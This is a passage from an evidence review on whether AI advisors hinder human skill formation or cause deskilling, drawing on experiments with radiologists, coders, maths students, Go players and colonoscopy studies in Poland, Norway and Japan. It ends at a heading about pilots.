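An AI prediction can also crowd out other information. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports an experiment in which radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it had most to add. When radiologists had both, their judgements moved further from a fully informed benchmark in those same cases.

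Some neglect of the history is rational, because a radiologist with better information about the image needs the history less. But the history's contribution fell about 2.6 times as much as this would justify. For example, if a better reading of the image justified cutting the history's contribution from 10 points to 8, the actual contribution would be closer to 5. The radiologists kept working actively but paid less attention to the history, and all but the most skilled groups showed the loss. For a radiologist, an AI prediction is close to the final answer, though a designer might count it as mere information because it names no treatment.

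### Who needs the answer spelled out

Less experienced chess players gained less from attention signals than experts did and often needed more explicit help. A warning that a moment is critical helps only someone who knows what to look for. The firefighters who thought every roof felt spongy would have gained little from a message to pay attention to the roof.

Explicit advice can solve this only if people accept it. In research by Renaud Foucart and Maya Jalloul, described in Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?*, most chess players who received expert advice stuck to their own first idea. The weaker players lost the most by ignoring it. The strongest players were the most likely to follow good advice, perhaps because they could see why it was good.

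For some decisions, though, a novice needs the rule more than the reasoning. The intensive-care doctors told Sivaraman and colleagues that protocol largely determines the first treatments for suspected sepsis and that delay is dangerous. One suggested software that presents the standard plan to people who haven't memorised the guidelines. The doctors wanted a different kind of help with decisions that vary between physicians, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatment. An explicit recommendation is easier to defend when the decision follows a protocol, because a supervisor can check the recommendation against it.

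It is riskier in the second kind, where a trainee may not be able to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Several pilots suggested that the system should show its recommendation only after they had decided for themselves. One compared this to a captain who doesn't mention the airport they prefer, because a first officer who hears it will probably agree.

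## Experiments on what people learn while advised

A first officer who always hears the captain's choice may also be slow to learn how to choose. To test whether advice slows learning in this way, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without an advisor, then test everyone unaided. The best tests use new cases, because people can remember an answer without learning the cue that pointed to it. They also take place days or weeks after practice, because people soon forget some of what they knew at the end of a session.

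Many studies don't test what people can do once the AI is taken away. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* cites one in which trainees diagnosed 55% of brain scans correctly with AI and 30% without it, and takes this as a sign of the software's educational potential. But the trainees were using the AI when they scored 55%, so the result doesn't show that they had learned anything.

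### Engineers learning a new tool

In a study for the AI company Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 software engineers. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, using instructions and web search. Half also had a chatbot that could write both programs. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. In the first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

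The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. While writing their programs, the typical engineer without AI ran into three errors and the typical engineer with AI ran into one. Some of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so the engineers had to work out how it behaved before they could go on. In terms of the recognition-primed model, their expectations failed and they had to reassess. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers learned by working through these errors, though the experiment did not test this by varying the number of errors.

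The researchers also sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the chatbot.

| What they used the chatbot for | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| A few questions at first, then writing all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Finding and fixing errors, again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 65% | 22 |
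| Code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Writing code, then questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, as well as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. People who retyped the chatbot's code by hand got about the same quiz scores as those who pasted it, so slowing down alone doesn't seem to be enough.

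Scores were lower with AI at every level of coding experience, which suggests that AI can also hinder experts when they have to learn something new. But the quiz tested explicit knowledge right after the task, and no participant needed Trio for their job. And unlike a chatbot, computer-aided detection marks the image without being asked, so a trainee can't protect their learning by asking better questions.

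### Answers and hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared different kinds of AI help, so it is better evidence about which kind does damage. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. Over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some without AI.

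Students using the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, then scored 17% lower in an exam where nobody could use AI. Students using the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI and did about as well in the exam. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that a school looking only at practice work might have concluded that both tools had dramatically improved learning.

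*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students overestimated how much they had learned, so trainees who feel they are learning with an advisor may be wrong. The hints prevented the harm, but the trial gives no reason to expect them to teach more than ordinary practice.

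Other trials mostly suggest that the harm to learning comes from giving people answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants. AI help improved their immediate results but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to roughly the 34th percentile. The harm fell mainly on people who had asked for solutions instead of hints, though here again people had chosen what to ask for.

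Researchers can influence that choice by changing the price of help, as *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) did with logic puzzles. Between the unaided first and last phases, participants' reward rate rose by 1.95 if they never had AI, 1.66 if it was expensive and 1.32 if it was cheap. Participants with cheap AI asked for more help than those with expensive AI. This order would be expected if each request slightly reduced learning, but even the largest difference could be due to chance.

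AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who had AI during a study session did better on a supervised test taken without it. The session raised scores by about one standard deviation without AI, and by roughly a quarter more with it. A smaller gain remained a week later. According to the review, students who had used the AI to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. Excluding students who broke the rules during the first test reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

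A full solution need not be harmful if it shows the reasoning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes a mathematics experiment with 274 people. Help written by ChatGPT, including worked solutions, produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for no help.

Outside experiments, people can usually get the answer if they want it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) analysed 3.2 million records from an online mathematics course. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on problems that a chatbot could easily solve fell by 26.9%. If trainee doctors behave the same way, a hospital can't count on them to choose hints over answers.

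### A prediction that disappears

The simulated-market experiment in Frankfurt by Bauer and colleagues used a task closer to pattern recognition than coding or algebra, because the meaning of each cue depended on the situation. The cues were the opinions of four imaginary experts. One was right 80% of the time when the economy was good and 50% when it was bad, and the reverse was true of another. Participants didn't know whether the economy was good or bad, so they had to judge that first to use the cues well.

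In the first half of the experiment, everyone made 30 decisions and learned the true outcome after each one. People without the machine's predictions improved from 55.6% correct in the first five decisions to 63.8% in the last five. People with the predictions improved from 68.7% to 73.9%, but mainly by overruling the predictions less often. They got no better at spotting wrong predictions and may have got worse.

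The group that saw predictions before making their own judgements did worse than the other group once the predictions stopped, although both had received the same feedback throughout. Prompt feedback is therefore not enough to protect learning if people see a good answer before they make their own judgement, as the cue-learning model also predicts.

Averaged over both halves, people who had the predictions at first still made more of their decisions correctly than the others did (66.8% compared with 62.7%). They were 11.5 points more accurate than the others while the predictions were available and 3.2 points less accurate afterwards. At those rates, such an aid improves overall accuracy if it is available more than 3.2 ÷ (11.5 + 3.2), or about 22%, of the time.

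The gap nearly closed within 30 unaided decisions, so this was a delay in learning rather than never-skilling. In an on-screen task, such a delay costs a few pence, but a paramedic whose software has failed would have to catch up while treating real patients. Participants also had to work out which of the four cues to trust, but all four were visible and labelled, so nobody had to learn to notice them.

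### Advice worth copying

Customer-support agents seem to have learned by following advice. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 agents whose software suggested replies during live chats. The suggestions raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among newer and less skilled agents. The most skilled agents resolved no more per hour, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

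The software occasionally failed for a few minutes or hours, which let the researchers see how agents worked without it. A month after getting the software, agents were hardly faster during an outage than before they first used it, but after three months they were faster. This gain appeared among agents who had followed many of the suggestions from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

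The evidence from outages is weaker than evidence from a randomised test. Agents seemed to save more time during outages (15% to 25% per chat) than when the software was working (10% to 15%), which suggests the chats during outages differed in some way from the others. The researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem.

In Frankfurt, by contrast, the people who relied less on the machine seemed to learn more. The difference may be due to what the software gave people. A suggested reply is an example of good work, and the agent can see how the customer reacts and use the same words tomorrow. A prediction that the market will rise doesn't help people judge which expert to believe next time. Advice at a fire could be of either kind. "Pull back" is only an instruction, while "the smoke is still dark a minute after the water went in" shows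 a trainee what to look for. Tsipursky warns that the studies did not test such explanations against each other, so this one remains a guess.

### Go players after AlphaGo

The best evidence that experts can improve their own judgement with AI comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020. For each move they used a superhuman program to calculate:

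gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move

If the program's move gives a player a 55% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 52%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was 3.5 points, and it barely changed after AlphaGo's victory, although players could see and discuss AlphaGo's moves. It fell markedly after October 2017, when free programs let players try out alternatives, see how the program would respond and check the chance of winning after each move. Professionals doing military service without access to the programs did not improve.

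*Computers and chess masters* reports that the gain was about two percentage points in less than two years and was larger among younger players. It was confined to roughly the first 50 moves. Shin and his colleagues saw no improvement in the middle of the game, where positions are more complicated and vary more between games.

Players probably learned to judge new positions better, since memorising the program's openings can't alone explain their improvement. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Moves that differed from the program's choice also improved. So did replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred move, and moves after the twentieth, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

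Other changes may have contributed. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. Professionals now keep more of these connected fights open at once, but this trend started around 2008, well before AlphaGo. Their error rates still rise as the fights accumulate.

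Professional Go players aren't allowed to consult a program during a game, so tournaments test their unaided skill. Cheating is possible online, however, and a 13-year-old professional confessed to it in 2020. Players use the programs between games to check judgements they have already made, so the software adds feedback without taking away practice. This is very different from an advisor that gives its advice while a doctor is still looking at the patient, and it may explain why Go players improved while the maths students with the ordinary chatbot got worse.

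Learning from the same program may make people's decisions too alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that chess players who had received more AI feedback on their games used a narrower range of openings as a group. If every commander in a fire service trained with one program, they might all fail to recognize the situations that the program handles badly.

### Training the eye

Reading X-rays depends on perceptual cues, so experiments with trainees who read them should reveal more about emergency work than experiments with code or algebra. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) asked 79 students to judge the depth of decay on 60 tooth surfaces. Four weeks later, a teacher gave them an hour's lesson with 20 other X-rays. Half the students saw each X-ray beside a copy with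 coloured marks from an AI system. The next day, all the students judged 60 surfaces on new X-rays without AI.

The students who had trained with AI averaged 27.7 out of 60 and the others 27.4. Neither lesson seems to have taught students much, since both groups had scored slightly higher beforehand, at 30.0 and 28.8. The result therefore doesn't show that AI is harmless to learners, because a lesson too short to improve students' judgement can't show whether the marks help or hinder them. The students also saw the marks beside the plain image, so they never had to make their own judgement first.

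Longer training may work better. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes medical students who got better at finding hip fractures after training on 100 cases with AI. Others trained on only 15 chest X-rays and did no better than a comparison group. The chest software looked for several conditions and was less accurate, so the number of cases may not be the only reason for the difference.

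*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to grade ultrasound images. Their average score was 52 after training with computer-aided diagnosis, 54 after lessons from an expert and 38 after studying alone. With so few residents, this is only weak evidence that software could stand in for a teacher. The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from AI, since residents studying alone might have done just as well with an answer key.

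AI can also provide practice cases instead of advice. In *Use of Expert-Validated AI-Generated Forensic Images in Case-Based Learning and Clinical Reasoning* (2026), medical students who learned from AI-generated pictures still had an advantage over their classmates five to six weeks later. Such pictures could help trainees prepare for emergencies they rarely see, provided experts check them, as they did here.

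### Judging first when time is short

Few studies have directly tested whether people learn more by judging a case before they see the advice. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2023 that students learned better when they attempted mathematics problems before seeing a language model's answers. But in the nutrition experiment described earlier, people who answered first learned nothing, perhaps because the experiment didn't make them compare their answers with the advice.

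Waiting for a trainee to commit to an answer during a fire or a resuscitation could lead to deaths, but an instructor can wait in a simulation or a debriefing. Software could replay the incident, stop at each decision and give its own assessment only after the trainee has answered, which is roughly how Go players use their programs. The feedback would be less reliable than in Go, because a Go program can evaluate every alternative move, while nobody can say with the same confidence what would have happened if the crew had attacked the fire from above.

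None of these trials trained firefighters, paramedics or emergency doctors with an advisor and then tested them without it under time pressure. None measured whether trainees who learned with an advisor become slower to notice that a situation has changed. The X-ray trials came closest to testing the perceptual side of recognition, but reading X-rays gives no practice in judging the heat of a room or the feel of a roof.

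The controlled experiments were also short, while a commander learns over many years. The Frankfurt participants caught up within 30 decisions because they no longer had the predictions and had to decide for themselves. A trainee who regularly works without the advisor might catch up in the same way, but one who always uses it has no such opportunity. No experiment has yet followed trainees long enough to find out what happens to those who never work without an advisor.

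## Clinicians tested without AI after using it

Hospitals have used some AI advisors for longer than any of these experiments lasted, and a few have measured how well their doctors work when the software is off. The best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a specialist steers a flexible tube through the large intestine and watches live video on a monitor. The doctor looks for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, mainly while withdrawing the tube. Computer-aided detection draws a box on the video around anything that resembles a polyp.

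Colonoscopy suits this question because doctors have to notice polyps on live video, and a pathologist can then check what they removed. Hospitals also track the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies that find at least one precancerous growth (adenoma). Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (Ahmed, Le Breton and Berzin, 2026) reports that recent guidelines raised the target rate from 25% to 35%.

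The adenoma detection rate is seriously limited because it doesn't measure how many adenomas doctors miss. If it falls, the doctors may have become worse at finding them, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas.

### Four centres in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the software was on some days and off others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived and in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after it arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

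Before the software arrived, the clinicians found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89).

A few doctors account for much of the drop. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 26 more patients, roughly two thirds of the total shortfall. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, so the difference seems to show how much the result depends on a few doctors.

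The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, after using AI as before (0.063 per colonoscopy versus 0.062). These growths are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a change.

### Whether AI caused the fall

The trial randomised which days had AI, so the aided and unaided patients after AI arrived are comparable. But the claim of deskilling rests on comparing unaided patients in the autumn with unaided patients in the winter, and that comparison was not randomised. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that it is unclear whether all the patients who went without AI after it arrived were part of the randomisation. Budzyń and colleagues write that the software switched on or off automatically by date for these patients too. If so, doctors could not have saved their difficult cases for the days with AI.

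The patients may have differed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. If the people who had been waiting were at lower risk, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were just as skilled as before. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possible confounder.

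The researchers also point out that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But the later group was also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for sex and age barely changed the result. The adjustment was fairly crude, however, because it only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy.

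Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before the AI software arrived. Afterward, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI and 22.4% of those examined on days without it. A change in the patients would easily explain why both later rates were lower. Deskilling could also explain it if doctors had started to search less carefully all the time and the software made up only part of the loss. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance.

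In patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.91 adenomas before AI was introduced and 1.92 after. If doctors had begun to miss a share of all adenomas, they should have found fewer in these patients too. This result points slightly towards a change in the patients, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out the drop that deskilling would cause.

Budzyń and colleagues chose three-month periods to limit other changes, and argue that such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in that time. This helps rule out the possibility that the doctors were getting older or more tired of the job, but it also makes deskilling more surprising, since they had built up their skill over decades. Lack of practice is a poor explanation, because the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. The researchers suspect that the doctors became less motivated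 and less focused, which could happen quickly and might reverse just as quickly.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors redirect their attention when a tool takes over part of a task. They might put less effort into watching for polyps and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. That would be sensible with the software on, and harmful only if they kept the habit with it off. The study can't test this because it recorded neither how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel nor what they looked at.

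In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to determine whether the effect is real. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* that other factors might have influenced the findings.

If the effect is real, it also casts doubt on the trials that made the software popular. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the doctors working without AI in such trials did badly because they had got used to it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors in each trial had used AI before.

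### Three phases in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study planned in advance, in which thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six doctors were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

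The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Doctors estimated each polyp's size by comparing it with an instrument in the picture.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
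| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The experienced doctors hardly changed as a group, with three getting better and three getting worse. They also hadn't done any better with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have had little enthusiasm for it, and some doctors in the study found its sound signal disturbing. People who mostly ignore an advisor have no reason to become dependent on it, so this is a weaker test of deskilling than it appears.

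The inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI (odds ratio 1.43, 1.11 to 1.84). After they lost it, the group's rate was 36.3%, which preserved more than half of the gain, but almost entirely because the better detectors were doing a larger share of the colonoscopies. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average starting rates, did very few in the last phase (14, 17 and 25). If every doctor had performed exactly as in the first phase, the group's rate in the last phase would have been 35.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03 adjusts for the change in each doctor's share of the work.

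So there was no clear lasting gain or loss, but AI may still have affected how these doctors learned. Their first-phase and last-phase colonoscopies were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors at this stage might have improved in that time without any software. If so, AI could have slowed their learning and left them where they started. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after a few hundred colonoscopies, which would make this less likely. Only a comparison group that never used AI could show whether these doctors would have improved without it.

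### How far the two studies disagree

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| AI during the second unaided period | Still in use on other days | Removed |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Odds ratio, after compared with before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

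Pedersen and colleagues think the second row of the table may explain the different results. The Polish doctors knew the software would be back within days, while the Norwegian doctors worked without it for months. A decline that fades as doctors work without the software would show clearly in Poland but only faintly in Norway, where the last phase averaged the first weeks without AI with the later ones.

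The difference in outcome measures may matter as much. The Polish rate includes tiny adenomas, which the Norwegian measure excludes. If using AI makes doctors worse mainly at spotting small growths, the Norwegian trial would have missed most of the decline. That decline would also matter less to patients, because small growths are less likely to become cancer.

The difference between the two studies may also be due to chance. A rough test of the difference between their odds ratios gives p = 0.07, and their confidence intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. For a doctor who starts with a detection rate of 28.4%, an odds ratio in that range means a fall to between 23.2% and 26.1%, a loss of about 2 to 5 percentage points. Both studies are consistent with a modest loss of this size.

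Both intervals are probably too narrow. The statistical models allow doctors to start at different levels but assume that AI changes every doctor's performance by the same amount, which seems implausible given the individual results. One study had 19 doctors and the other had 6, so a different group could have produced noticeably different results. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the phenomenon, and that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

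### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, included more doctors than either of these studies and is more encouraging about deskilling. It followed doctors at one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and doctors worked both with and without it. The analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and the others showed no significant change.

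This is evidence against a large decline when doctors use AI intermittently, as they did in Poland. But all the doctors had access to AI, so the study can't show how much the better ones would have improved without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

Henry and East (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answer that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would probably not have needed help to see them, and that the patients probably differed in some way the researchers had not measured.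 This explanation is more plausible, but it also means that matching the patients did not make the two groups fully alike, which is a problem for every comparison between them.

There is less evidence about newcomers. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors who had trained with or without AI. Those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, but with only six doctors, differences in talent could easily produce such a result. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomised trials, found that every trial measured detection with the software on and none tested the same people later without it.

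### Where doctors look

Doctors who get used to AI drawing boxes around suspected polyps might stop searching the image themselves. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tracked the eye movements of 21 people, 11 of them experienced, as they watched 29 short colonoscopy videos. Seventeen videos contained a polyp, and the other 12 contained only false alarms by the software. Everyone watched the videos once with AI and once without, three weeks apart.

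With AI, participants' eyes typically travelled 233 cm per video instead of 249 cm, a drop of about 6.5%. The drop was about 11% in videos without polyps, where people had to keep searching. Participants also mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often with AI, in a median of six videos instead of four. The software usually detected a polyp in 1.2 seconds, but people took about 2.9 seconds with or without its help, perhaps because they checked each box the software drew before responding.

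Budzyń and colleagues cite this experiment as support for their explanation. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, go further and conclude that doctors using AI wait for its markings instead of searching systematically. The results don't show this. Participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps in both conditions, so the test was too easy to show whether the shorter eye movements did any harm. The eye movements also changed while the AI was on, but the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas while it was off. Researchers would have to show that doctors keep searching more narrowly after the AI is turned off.

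There is better evidence that the search itself matters. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a randomised trial in which an eye tracker guided doctors to look at the edges of the screen. With guidance, doctors found adenomas in 53.3% of patients, compared with 39.2% without it, in about the same time. The doctors knew when they were being guided, so they may have tried harder. Still, the 14-point difference suggests that even a small, lasting change in where doctors look could affect what they find.

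*Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps* (Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues, 2023) distinguished polyps that people never looked at (search failures) from those they looked at but did not recognise (recognition failures). Either kind of failure could lower a detection rate, and neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tracked the doctors' eyes. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection* is the registration of a completed eye-tracking study of 52 live colonoscopies. That study should at least show whether the change in gaze occurs outside the laboratory.

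### Radiologists after 26 months with AI

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* avoids the main weakness of the Polish study because the patients were the same throughout. Three senior radiologists had reported on 980 chest scans before they used AI for such scans. They then used it routinely for about 26 months to find nodules, small spots in the lung that are occasionally cancer. After they stopped, each radiologist reread their own old scans without AI, and again after three months without the software.

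The clinicians originally reported nodules in 37.8% of the scans. They reported them in 26.5% just after they stopped using AI, and in 43.2% three months later. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less, and the Norwegian polyp measure would have left out findings that small.

This is the clearest sign so far of a decline that reverses within months, and it would fit both the Polish and Norwegian results. But it comes from only three radiologists, whose original readings were for patient care and whose later ones were for research. The final rate was also higher than the original, whereas recovering a lost skill should only bring people back to where they started. The radiologists may have remembered some scans from the second reading or become more willing to report tiny spots. If their willingness to report changed once, it could also have changed before the second reading. The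 researchers had no independent record of which nodules were real, so a higher rate is not necessarily better.

Evidence from other specialties is scarce. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 but relies on the Polish study alone for direct evidence of how doctors perform without AI after using it. There seems to be no comparable study of emergency doctors.

Hospitals sometimes withdraw AI, and they can then test whether clinicians who used it have lost skill. Packer, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology*, surveyed staff at a British hospital trust two months after it stopped using software that prioritised chest X-rays. Forty of 187 people replied. Only five of them interpreted X-rays, and one of those five had grown reliant on the tool. The survey did not measure anyone's accuracy.

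### A trial that would settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order. Such trials work best when the effects of the first period have worn off before the second begins, but a lingering effect is what the researchers want to measure. Randomly assigning doctors to separate groups would be simpler.

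A study could have one group of doctors use AI for every colonoscopy for a year, a second use it four days out of five, and a third not use it at all. All three would then work without AI for three months. Researchers would measure every doctor's unaided detection rate before the year began, in the first weeks after the AI was turned off, and at the end of the three months. The third group would show how much rates change anyway with the seasons, the patients and the doctors' experience. The second would test the regular practice without AI that van de Sande and colleagues recommend. A rate that fell at first and then recovered would confirm what the lung study suggests.

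Doctors should also take a video test at each stage, with polyps whose positions the researchers already know. Everyone would see the same polyps, so differences between patients could not explain a decline. Eye tracking would show whether doctors had stopped looking in the right places or had stopped recognising what they saw. Paying half of them for correct answers would help distinguish a lack of effort from a loss of skill.

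The trial would have to be large. With the usual standards (80% power and a 5% significance level), the number of colonoscopies needed in each group is roughly:

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates being compared. Detecting a fall from 28% to 24%, which would fit both existing studies, would take about 1,900 colonoscopies in each group. But colonoscopies by the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each adds less information than one by a new doctor. If each doctor contributed 50 and the correlation between results from the same doctor was 0.02, the number would roughly double, to about 3,700 colonoscopies by 75 doctors in each group. Adjusting for each doctor's starting rate would reduce this, but probably not to the 13 or 19 doctors in the existing studies.

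There is little basis yet for calling it harmful to withhold AI from patients for a year, though some doctors may object. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that no randomised trial has shown that the software reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths, and many of the extra growths it finds are very small adenomas. According to Zhou, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation in its 2025 guideline on whether to use it.

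### From polyps to emergencies

Paramedics watching a heart monitor, like colonoscopists, have to pick out brief cues from a changing picture. If using AI makes colonoscopists less attentive when they work without it, the same could happen to paramedics.

Colonoscopy differs from firefighting once someone has noticed the cue. A colonoscopist who is unsure about a polyp can stop, rinse the area and look again, whereas the laundry-chute fire kept burning while the commander reassessed it. None of these studies tested whether clinicians could reassess a situation while it continued to change.

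Colonoscopists also get less feedback on their mistakes than fire commanders do. A colonoscopist who misses a polyp may not hear about it for years, if ever, so the box AI draws around an overlooked polyp may be the only correction they get. A commander who misreads a fire often finds out within minutes. Colonoscopists can therefore learn more from AI, while commanders are more likely to notice if their skills decline.

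Commanders may also recover their skills more slowly, because they get less practice than doctors like these. The radiologists' reporting rate rebounded within three months. The Polish doctors found an adenoma in about a quarter of their patients, but a commander whose software fails may not see another spongy roof for years.

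## Skill loss under older automation

Airline pilots face much the same problem as that commander. They rely on automatic systems for most of a flight and may go years without an emergency in which those systems fail. But pilots have worked this way for decades, far longer than doctors have worked with AI, and researchers can test them by switching off the automation in a simulator.

The autopilot flies the aircraft, while the flight director only shows the pilot which way to steer, using crossbars on the main display. The flight director therefore works much like an advisor.

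### Steering by hand

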